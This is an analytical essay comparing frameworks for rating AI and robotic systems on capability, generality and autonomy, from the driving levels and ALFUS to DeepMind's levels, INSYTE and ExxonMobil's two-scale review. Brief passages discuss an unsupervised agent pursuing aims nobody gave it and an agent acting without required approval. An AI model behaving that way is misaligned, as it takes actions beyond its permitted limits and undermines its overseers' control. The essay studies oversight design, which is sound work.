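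The Board also blamed levels for bad designs. It argued that engineers who aim for the next level add functions to the machine instead of asking what the machine and its crew need to do together. The resulting systems cope badly with surprises, and the military has to assign more staff to compensate. The Board reported that it wasn't uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft.

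The claim that levels led to bad designs is less convincing. The Board gives other explanations for the trouble, including the rush to get the aircraft into war zones and a demand for round-the-clock patrols that went far beyond what they were designed for. It doesn't try to separate the effects of these pressures from the effect of levels. But a drone can be at several levels at once whether or not the claim about bad designs is true.

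In place of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine each system from three points of view:

- **Whose work it supports.** This could be the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team or the commander of the whole mission.
- **When it helps.** A computer might plan the route before take-off, watch for failures in flight and sort the data after landing.
- **What it costs.** There are five trade-offs to consider. For example, software that gives the best possible results in expected conditions may do badly in unexpected ones.

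A designer who follows this advice gets an account of who does what and when, but no grade to show which of two drones is more autonomous. The Board would probably reply that this comparison makes little sense until someone names a mission, since in its view an autonomous capability has "no value without context".

### A mine and a toaster

Systems can still be compared without levels. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, cite the Board's decision and suggest that people who argue about autonomous weapons use one word for three independent things.

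Automated machines differ in their relationship to the person in charge. Some stop and wait for a person, some carry on while a person watches and can intervene, and some carry on with nobody able to intervene. Machines also differ in complexity, from a mechanical thermostat, through software that follows rules, to a robot that teaches itself to walk. Finally, they differ in the task they have taken over.

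A land mine and a toaster would be at the same level on a scale of human control, and also on a scale of complexity. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and nobody controls either once it has been set, although a person can stop the toaster early. Neither scale would show that the land mine kills people while the toaster browns bread.

The military drones of the time were much more complex than the mine, but Scharre and Horowitz point out that a person controlled every use of their weapons. Ranking the two by sophistication would therefore put them in the wrong order for autonomy.

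Scharre and Horowitz's third dimension also applies within a single machine. An "autonomous car" may find its own way across town, but a person still picks the destination. They conclude that it's meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the function.

Only the first of their dimensions, which is roughly permitted autonomy, matches a term used for AI here. Complexity is not the same as capability, since a simple toaster can do its job well and a complex, self-taught robot can keep falling over. The third dimension is more about what is at stake than how many tasks a machine can perform. It also isn't really a scale, because tasks have no natural order unless someone ranks them by risk.

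These examples establish that the three can vary independently, but not how often they do. Scharre and Horowitz give one reason why autonomy might rise without any gain in sophistication. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire by themselves under human supervision, because some attacks arrive too quickly for a person to respond. The lack of time made autonomy necessary whether the weapon was simple or sophisticated.

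### Three scores and a doubtful total

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had already tried giving robots separate scores. In 2003 it began holding workshops on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the results. (This is Hui-Min Huang, not the Huang who ranked AI agents.) ALFUS has three axes: how complex the mission is, how difficult the surroundings are, and how independent the system is of people.

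Huang and colleagues argue for three axes, using a washing machine as their first example. It needs nobody during a wash, so a scale of human involvement alone would put it near the top. They think this ranking must be wrong because washing clothes in a drum is an easy job in a predictable place. An ant raises a similar problem because it is as independent of human operators as any robot could be. With three axes, the ant and a fully independent robot can share a score for independence and differ on the other two.

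But the group never quite settled what "autonomy" meant. Huang and colleagues also define the level of autonomy as the independence axis alone, as does NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary for the project. By that definition, the washing machine has a high level of autonomy.

To score a robot, an evaluator breaks its mission into small tasks, rates each task on several measures, and combines the ratings using weights for importance. In one example, a robot on a reconnaissance mission has to move to a safe observing distance. The task gets a 6 on one measure and an 8 on another, which has a weight of 1.2:

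(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. Huang and colleagues had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed number, so a robot's score could depend on a convention unrelated to the robot. They also saw that an average can hide a low score. A robot that can barely perceive its surroundings can't carry out a complex manoeuvre, however good its planning, and in such cases they suggest using the lower score.

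Did they then combine the three axes into one number? They considered it, and described a weighted average of all three as possible but "probably an over-simplified index". In their diagram of the framework, the box for the single number is greyed out. They illustrate the problem with three possible designs for a robot:

| Design | Mission complexity | Difficulty of surroundings | Independence from people | Total |
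|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

Design B does a simple job with little help, and Design C does a complicated one in easy surroundings. The total wouldn't help a rescue team choose between them. Huang and colleagues kept the scores separate in ALFUS but left open whether a total might still be useful for weighing costs and benefits. Huang later wrote in *Feedback on the initial draft of the AI Risk Management Framework* that the three aspects must be considered together, which is good advice but doesn't require adding up the scores.

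Separate axes caused problems too. In a search for survivors, rubble is part of the environment but also makes the mission hard, and the group tried merging the mission and environment axes before deciding to keep both. It also considered a "hidden" fourth axis for the machine's own performance, since a faster processor or a longer arm lets a robot do more. ALFUS left such differences to show up in the mission and environment scores, so, like the driving levels, it has no separate rating for how well a system does its job.

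### Why the ladders survived

Despite these criticisms, single scales are still the usual way to rank automation. Porter and colleagues accept that levels have helped people from different professions compare systems and plan their development. SAE International's *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which looks back on the standard's first ten years, credits it with giving the field a common terminology. The US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its automated vehicle policy, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* reported.

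The best argument for the driving levels is that many people need a quick answer to a practical question. A buyer wants to know whether she can read a book on the way to work. At Level 2 she can't, at Level 3 she can if she stays ready to take over, and at Level 4 she can go to sleep. For a lawmaker who wants to ban drivers from watching films, the line between Levels 2 and 3 is a good place to start, because Level 2 is the highest level at which the driver must watch the road. Eight separate ratings would describe the car better, but everyone who used them would have to draw that line themselves. The levels also leave out skill, but that matters little for this purpose because a regulator can test how well a car drives and set a separate standard for it.

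The shorthand works because the driver's duties come in a natural order. A car that can cope with its own failures must also be able to watch the road, and a car that can drive while watching the road must also be able to steer and brake. At each level up to Level 4, the car therefore takes over another duty and keeps the earlier ones. Some features don't fit this order. Automatic emergency braking, for example, watches for a crash and brakes to prevent it, but leaves the ordinary driving to the person. J3016 excludes such features because they act only for a moment, and excluding them also keeps the levels consistent with the order of duties.

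The driving levels also cover just one job. Engineers state a driving feature's level along with the conditions it is designed for, known as its operational design domain, so a full description might be "Level 4, in the city centre, in dry weather". This description already separates autonomy from the range of conditions. A general-purpose AI system might write software and answer medical questions, and there is no agreed, ordered list of duties for people to hand over to it. An AI scale can use the same numbers from 0 to 5, but it lacks the single shared task that makes one Level 4 car comparable with another.

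## How do schemes with several axes describe a system?

A scheme that rates capability, generality and autonomy on five levels each allows 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 profiles, while a five-level ladder describes only five of them. Leaving out the other 120 may do no harm if nobody builds a system that fits them. If someone does, anyone classifying that system on the ladder has to assign it a level meant for a different kind of system.

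Profiles avoid this problem, but many pairs can't be ranked, because each profile is higher than the other on some axis. The chance that one of two randomly picked profiles outranks the other is 42% for the 125 profiles and below 3% for a scheme with eight axes of six levels each.

### A car and a chatbot

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on four axes. Two of the axes are efficacy, which is roughly how much a system can change its surroundings, and goal complexity, which is how complicated an aim it can pursue.

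| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three axes and the same on generality, so no weighting of the axes would put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead.

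The ratings alone don't place Claude above or below the Waymo car. The car rates higher on autonomy and efficacy, Claude rates higher on generality, and they tie on goal complexity. Their overall order therefore depends on how the axes are weighted. If all four axes count equally, the car scores 14 and Claude scores 13. If generality counts double, both score 16. If it counts triple, Claude scores 19 and the car scores 18.

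Three of the six possible pairs in the table (50%) have an order, compared with about 23% expected for random profiles on four such axes. This might mean the properties tend to rise together, but four hand-picked examples are far too few to tell.

### When one number is enough

A single ladder of levels works well when systems' scores on the different axes rise together. Clothes shops rely on a similar pattern when they label a child's shirt "age 7–8". Height, chest size and arm length are different measurements, but they increase together closely enough that one label fits most children. Similarly, if every AI system with a 3 for capability also had roughly a 3 for generality and autonomy, "Level 3" would describe them all quite well. This depends on which systems people build, so a ladder can become misleading if new systems have a different mix of scores, even when its definitions stay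 the same.

A weighted total is another way to get a single number, and it is legitimate if its weights are stated. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning, mathematics and visual processing, and states that each domain counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%.

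A reader who dislikes the equal weights can recalculate the total with different weights. The order wouldn't reverse, because GPT-5 scores higher in seven domains and the same in the other three, but the size of the gap would change. If only storing new long-term memories counted, both models would score zero.

Stating the weights still leaves a choice about how to combine the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. GPT-5's zero for memory storage costs it only ten points out of a hundred. Fourati recalculates the score with averages that penalise weak domains more heavily:

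- The ordinary average gives GPT-5 58%, a point more than Hendrycks and colleagues' table.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives 16%.
- Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results of a whole range of such rules, gives 24%.

The geometric mean should be zero because one of the ten scores is zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the resulting 16%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because percentages from two different tests can easily be close by chance.

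*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) sensibly proposes publishing the total under two sets of weights, one equal and one favouring the domains most central to intelligence, such as reasoning. If the totals are within five points of each other, the equal weights did little harm. A gap of more than ten points suggests that the profile is uneven and that readers should look at the separate scores.

These totals cover capability and generality, where a higher score is better. Autonomy is harder to include because people disagree about whether more of it should raise or lower the total. An investor might give an agent extra points for running unattended, while a safety inspector might take points off. A total that includes autonomy therefore needs a stated purpose as well as stated weights.

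### DeepMind's levels of skill and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system on two axes: performance, their word for capability, and whether the system is narrow or general. The examples below are theirs.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
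| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

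From Level 2 up, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on a few.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. That rating is now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 4 out of 10 points for mathematics, but GPT-5 got all 10 in 2025.

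Performance and breadth are different properties, but rating breadth requires first choosing a standard of performance. The original table therefore lists the 2023 chatbots twice, as Competent narrow AI for essays and simple code and as Emerging general AI for everything else. A fuller description would give the share of tasks that a system completes at each level. Morris and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that developers publish the mixture of levels in a model's documentation.

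The scale also has only two grades of generality, so a coding agent that can take on most programming jobs counts as narrow, just like a program that only plays chess. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system must do and what share of them it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't good at everything either.

The performance levels describe what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people didn't know how to write good instructions for it.

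### What does it mean to "unlock" autonomy?

Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own table of six levels. For each level, they predict how capable a system needs to be before people are likely to use it successfully with that much autonomy.

| Autonomy level | How people and AI share the work | Likely once AI reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
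| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" levels of autonomy but doesn't determine them. A more capable system gives people more ways to use it, but they may still prefer a less autonomous one. Even when fully self-driving cars are on sale, a learner will need a car without automation for the driving test. Morris and colleagues also expect people to give the same AI different amounts of autonomy in different circumstances.

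On this view, capability limits how much autonomy will work well, and people choose to permit some level below that limit. They can also permit more. A shop can leave a bad chatbot alone with its customers, giving it plenty of autonomy even though it does a poor job. The table doesn't rule this out because it covers only successful uses, so it can't show how much autonomy a weak system has. The pairings of levels are also predictions, not based on data about how people used real systems.

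The top level of the table again mixes permission with ability. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of Level 5 implicitly assumes an aligned system, meaning one that acts as people intend. Such a system can work without continuous oversight and consults someone when necessary. If a company leaves an agent to run by itself and the agent starts pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, the agent has full permitted autonomy but fits neither Level 5 nor any lower level. This gap is serious because an unsupervised system with the wrong aims is the case that worries safety researchers most.

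Morris and colleagues also list misalignment as an example of a risk that Level 5 introduces. That risk is compatible with the definition of Level 5 only if the definition describes the system people believe they are deploying, which may differ from the one they actually deploy.

Level 4 has a smaller problem with its example, which is the use of AI to advance science, as in protein folding. A protein-structure predictor runs only on request and hardly leads the work, so its place near the top of an autonomy scale probably reflects its skill rather than its autonomy.

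### Four axes for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their four axes for AI agents. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and give it these levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0: None | Act only as someone dictates |
| 1: Restricted | Do a single automated task, with direct oversight of all others |
| 2: Partial | Do a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over |
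| 3: Intermediate | Do most tasks independently, with human input on critical decisions |
| 4: High | Do all tasks independently in certain circumstances |
| 5: Full | Do all tasks without oversight or control |

Much of the wording is about how many tasks a system does (one, a range, most or all), which is a way to measure generality. A robot lawnmower that cuts the grass all summer while its owners are away could be at Level 1, because it does a single automated task, or at Level 5, because it does all of its tasks without oversight.

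This wording has a reasonable defence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the scale from the driving levels, in which the "tasks" are parts of one job, such as steering and watching the road. If "all tasks" means all parts of the system's own job, the scale does measure autonomy. Their ratings mostly follow this reading. The Waymo car gets a 4 for autonomy and only a 2 for generality, because it drives by itself but does little else. This reading doesn't work for a general assistant, which has no single job to divide into parts.

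The two systems with a 3 for autonomy also got it for different reasons. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but its score mostly reflects the human help it needs around its task, since people have to start and end the games and deal with technical trouble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score reflects its ability to carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.

Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of place in which it has them:

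| Effect on the environment | Simulated | Through people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The middle column is for systems that affect the real world only when a person interprets their output or acts on it. ChatGPT-3.5 is in this column, since its answers change nothing until someone reads them. Efficacy therefore depends partly on human involvement. If a factory removes the worker who carries out an AI's instructions and connects the AI directly to the machines, the AI's efficacy rises along with its autonomy.

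Software agents don't fit any column well. A program that sells shares on its own isn't in a simulation, doesn't act through people and doesn't touch physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the middle column, but note that it can also act more directly by operating other software. A separate rating for access would handle such cases better.

Goal complexity runs from a single aim that a system can pursue fairly directly to open-ended aims that it generates for itself. Turning off a light is a simple goal, and setting a country's interest rate is a complex one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that testers could estimate complexity from how long a task takes people. Goal complexity would then be the axis that most closely matches autonomous capability, rather than the autonomy axis.

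None of the four axes compares a system's skill with that of humans. AlphaGo's profile could belong to almost any program that plays Go, since the only hint of its strength is that the generality scale refers to "mastering" a task. A regulator can learn from the four axes that an AI surgeon works alone on living patients, but not whether it is good at surgery.

### INSYTE's eight axes

Porter and colleagues think four axes are too few. They object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight on the same axis, and ignore that some physical environments are much harder to work in than others. Their own scheme, INSYTE, has eight axes in four groups.

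| Group | Axis | What a high rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Underspecification | Engineers set broad objectives instead of detailed rules |
| Design | Adaptiveness | The system copes with changes that nobody foresaw |
| Functionality | Breadth | It does many kinds of task |
| Functionality | Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps |
| Environment | Diversity | It deals with many kinds of people, objects and rules |
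| Environment | Dynamism | Its surroundings change often, quickly or a lot |
| Independence | From intervention | It works without people stepping in |
| Independence | From oversight | People examine its work only after an accident or incident |

Each of the eight axes has six levels, from 0 to 5, which allows 6⁸ = 1,679,616 patterns. Users answer questions on an online worksheet, give a reason for each rating, and get a radar chart, a web-shaped diagram with one spoke for each axis.

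Splitting independence into how much help a system needs and how closely people watch it is an improvement. Porter and colleagues point out that a system may need very little help and still have someone watching it constantly because the law requires it. A single autonomy rating would reflect only one of these facts or fall somewhere in between.

INSYTE's intervention axis combines ability and permission, which other frameworks rate separately. It measures how much a system "can, and is intended to" do without human intervention. A skilled coding agent whose user insists on approving every action would rate high on what it can do alone but low on what it is intended to do alone. Porter and colleagues tell users to rate a system as they intend to deploy it, so this agent would get the low rating. The chart would then not show that the agent could work alone if its user changed a setting.

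INSYTE doesn't rate skill either. Depth measures how complex a task is, regardless of how well the system does it, so a surgical robot that sews neatly and one that leaves crooked stitches could have identical charts.

The main benefit of having so many axes is that they reveal bad combinations. One person who tried INSYTE gave the example of a system with rigid rules in a rapidly changing environment, though either rating might be fine by itself. Porter and colleagues add that if a system's tasks are very complex, even an expert is unlikely to be able to check them in real time. A hospital may therefore be wrong to rely on a doctor to catch such a system's mistakes.

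### Did people find INSYTE usable?

Porter and colleagues tested INSYTE with 16 researchers, medics, engineers and safety specialists. Half of them worked in healthcare, and half had at least ten years' experience. Each applied the worksheet to an AI system, such as a robotaxi, a medical robot or an air traffic control system, and then filled in a questionnaire. After a first round with seven participants, Porter and colleagues clarified the levels and added examples, then ran a second round with the other nine.

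Porter and colleagues counted the process as acceptable to people who found it easy, quite easy or a matter of "some effort". That share rose from 57% in the first round to 100% in the second. The clearer wording may have caused the improvement, but the two groups were small and made up of different people. Some people in the second round still had trouble choosing between Levels 2 and 3, and one wasn't sure whether the user of a medical decision tool counted as part of the system.

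Fifteen of the 16 participants thought INSYTE could be useful in their work. The other, who worked in software development, thought it would suit regulators and standards bodies better. The participants were most positive about using it to help people from different professions understand each other.

These results show that specialists can fill in the worksheet and that most of them like it. Porter and colleagues don't report whether two people rating the same system would give it the same profile. Agreement between raters matters more than ease of use when comparing systems, because a difference between two charts might come from the raters, who could disagree on any of the eight ratings.

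Participants especially liked the radar chart, but it can mislead, so it's safer to read the numbers. Viewers naturally take a bigger shape to mean a more advanced system, but the shape's size depends partly on the order of the axes. Suppose a system scores 5 on four axes and 0 on the other four. Its shape fills three-eighths of the chart if the four 5s are next to each other, but has no area if they alternate with the 0s.

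### No scheme rates all three cleanly

The table below compares what the schemes rate.

| Scheme | Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Six levels, against people | Narrow or general | Six levels, but the top one assumes alignment | Not rated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Complexity of goals, but not skill | Six levels | Six levels, in words that count tasks | Part of efficacy |
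| Porter and colleagues | Complexity of tasks, but not skill | Six levels of breadth | Two axes, one of which mixes ability with permission | Not rated |

Only Morris and colleagues measure how well a system does its job compared with people. The other two schemes don't, and neither do the driving levels or ALFUS, the three-axis scheme for robots. Their designers mostly wanted to describe how people deploy a system, and may have expected separate tests to show whether it works.

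Each axis can be used without the rest of its scheme. Someone who wants a cleaner profile could combine the performance levels from Morris and colleagues, the generality levels from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and INSYTE's oversight axis, but would still need to add a rating for access.

### The costs of a profile

Profiles take longer to explain than levels. INSYTE's participants thought the scheme would help communication, but they were professionals who had just spent time working through it.

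The amount of testing required is a bigger drawback. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its levels, proposes a profile of ten mental abilities, including memory, reasoning, attention and social understanding. For each ability, testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same wide range of tasks, then work out what share of the people the system beats.

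Good tests are missing for several of the ten abilities, including attention, learning and social understanding. Many existing tests are public, so their answers may be in a model's training data. The sample of people has to represent all adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compared systems with people who have the relevant skill. A system could beat half the general public at algebra and still be worse than most people who use algebra at work, so percentiles from the two schemes aren't interchangeable.

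Tools further complicate testing, because a memory test becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. The rating then applies to a particular combination of model and tools, so testers may have to repeat the tests whenever a developer changes either.

Profiles of this kind are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten abilities as matching at least half the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but being above the median on all ten is much rarer. If the abilities were unrelated, about one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but still less than half.

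All this work would produce a profile of capability and generality, but autonomy would still need to be measured. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) as a separate subject that needs its own tests. Exercised autonomy depends partly on these tendencies, such as how readily an agent stops to ask a question. Lassiter and Bent found no standard collection of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, and started one.

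It is also harder to write rules for a profile. A rule based on a ladder can apply to "Level 3 and above", but a profile has no single cutoff. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using each axis for a different decision. More autonomy would call for closer monitoring, more efficacy for stronger safety measures, and more complex goals for better ways to check that the system is doing what people want. Generality would help decide whether rules for one industry are enough.

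Basing each rule on a single axis keeps it simple, but some dangers come from combinations, such as a system that runs unattended and has access to a company's bank account. A rule against that combination needs two thresholds, and a company could avoid the rule by staying just below either one.

Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate a single risk score from an INSYTE chart. To do this, they would have to choose a weight for each of the eight axes and decide whether a low rating on one can make up for a high rating on another.

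## Can autonomy be set separately from ability?

A separate axis for autonomy is useful only if autonomy can change while a system's other ratings stay the same. The coding agent that runs unattended after someone changes a setting suggests that it can. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that better models need not lead to more autonomy, because developers can choose how much autonomy a system has.

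The argument depends on its definition of autonomy as a matter of how developers design an agent. Autonomy in this sense is close to permitted autonomy, and developers presumably have some control over it. It's less clear how much they can change through design, or whether the agent will then behave as they intended.

### One request, five roles

Feng and colleagues imagine an agent, built on a leading model of 2025, that shares a computer with its user. It operates the computer through the screen and can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

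At Level 1 the user is an **operator**, who decides, for example, to read some reports first and look at data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and offers to complete lines of code. The user does the planning, even if the agent could plan the whole project.

At Level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides the work, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. When the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

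At Level 3 the user is a **consultant**. The agent does most of the planning and nearly all the work, but asks the user which topics to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but can't take control.

At Level 4 the user is an **approver**. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It stops only when it can't continue alone, for instance at a login screen, or when it reaches an action that needs the user's approval. It picks a format for the final report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants.

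At Level 5 the user is an **observer**. The agent finds the literature, downloads data, analyses it and writes a finished report with charts. The user can read a log of the agent's activity and switch the agent off in an emergency, but can't give it further instructions.

The same agent can be anything from a writing aid to an unsupervised researcher. Most of the differences between these roles are in the software around the model, such as whether the user can edit the agent's plan, and developers can change that software without retraining the model.

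A low level of autonomy may make sense even for a very capable agent. Someone learning a language gains more from translating a text than from having an agent do it, and a mistake in high-stakes work can have serious consequences. Feng and colleagues think Level 5, the highest level, might be justified when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect the outside world.

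### Where ability comes back in

Feng and colleagues sketched the five versions of the research agent but didn't build them. The sketches show that the roles make sense for one agent, but not that the agent would do well in all of them.

Some roles require the agent to have specific skills. A Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are important enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If the agent judges badly, it will act without approval, like a Level 5 agent, in some of the cases where approval matters most. The user can list actions that always need approval, but the list will cover only what the user thought of in advance.

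Ability also affects how well an agent works at a given level. A weak model can run at Level 5, but its small errors may build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. Feng and colleagues reply that a less capable agent can still work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, and that a more capable model makes an agent more effective at every level. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' view that capability "unlocks" autonomy.

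The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on ability. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is rated Level 5. Otherwise the testers repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement, starting with simple approvals, until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

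Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with a consultant would be at Level 3. If its developers then install a better model that scores 85% alone, the agent moves to Level 5 even though nobody has changed the user's role, because the test measures autonomous capability.

An agent can also fail the first round because its developers built it to wait for approval, however skilled it is. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent was unable to continue or wasn't allowed to. Feng and colleagues want testers to log how the user got involved, which would help if they also logged why the agent stopped each time.

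### An unsupervised calculator

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, how much agency an agent has depends largely on its tools, so the term roughly corresponds to access to tools.

For example, an unsupervised agent with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. An agent that has many tools but regularly asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

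The comparison is useful for deciding what to restrict. Letting the calculator agent run over the weekend adds little risk, because it can still only do arithmetic. Giving it the password to a bank account could add a lot of risk, even if its supervision stays the same.

Developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately, but an outside body can't certify it without knowing the agent's capability and what it has access to. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which such a body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing databases may face new situations in which it ought to ask for approval.

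Feng and colleagues also count other AI agents as users, since one agent often gives work to another. An agent that needs approval from a second AI agent could therefore be at Level 4 even if no person ever sees its work. This definition is reasonable for designing software, but a regulator who wants human oversight would have to check whether the approver is a person.

### Two scales at an oil company

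ExxonMobil has to decide how much freedom to give the agents it already uses. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate each system on two scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company permits it to do.

| Level | C: what the system can do | A: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out a small task each time a person calls it |
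| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice that a person may act on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carry out a series of steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run entire operations independently | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set in advance |

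Reviewers start by assessing the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they can consider. A C3 system, for example, can have A3 autonomy at most. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

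Each organisation has to define acceptable risk itself, because the scales don't. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaire, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that other organisations use their own. Two companies could therefore agree on what an agent can do but permit it different amounts of autonomy, and the framework is meant to allow this.

### The agent that repairs data

Zheng and colleagues apply the scales to a system that finds and repairs gaps in the company's data, including readings from drilling sensors. When an engineer asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to more specialised agents, which locate the gaps, read logs to find the cause, and start a job to fill in the missing data.

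Each specialised agent is at C3 by itself, but the whole system is at C4 because it can break a goal into steps and coordinate the agents that carry them out. A company that checked only the individual agents would underestimate what they can do together.

ExxonMobil allows the system only A3 autonomy, which it calls "eyes on". A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. Without this supervision, a repair job could corrupt data that depends on it, introduce unnoticed errors or waste a lot of computing power. Zheng and colleagues say the company isn't prepared to give the agent more autonomy on a platform that production depends on, however capable the agent is.

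A3 isn't too generous, because engineers can check the output against reliable records, each specialised agent takes only three or four reasoning steps at a time, and the repairs are reversible. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the mistake, so the system still needs supervision. The company could equally have chosen A2, in which the system recommends repairs and engineers carry them out. The company could move between A2 and A3 without reassessing the system's capability.

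A second system helps engineers review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is at C3, but the company allows it only A2, so it can advise and not act. Its conclusions are harder to check, and decisions about equipment already down a well are hard to undo.

The two cases support the claim that permission should depend on the job as well as the system. But in both cases, the system has one level less autonomy than its capability would allow. If this were always true, reviewers could subtract one from the capability level and would not need the second scale. Two examples can't rule this out, though the A2 option for the data system suggests that the gap can vary. Zheng and colleagues also say that a system may operate at its maximum level if the company understands and manages the risks well.

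### How separate are the two scales?

The capability scale still uses the language of autonomy at the top. A C5 system can "run entire operations independently", with self-running supply chains and unmanned manufacturing as examples. "Independently" is a fair word for autonomous capability, because running an operation alone is an ability. But "unmanned" describes a factory from which the owner has removed the people, and a system that can run the factory alone is equally capable whether or not the owner does this.

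Design choices can also lower a capability rating. Zheng and colleagues say the data system falls short of C5 because it can't continuously monitor itself and adapt, and because its engineers deliberately keep its chains of reasoning short. The engineers do this because current models become unreliable over longer chains, so the limit reflects ability as well as choice. Still, removing it might raise the system's capability rating without any improvement in the model.

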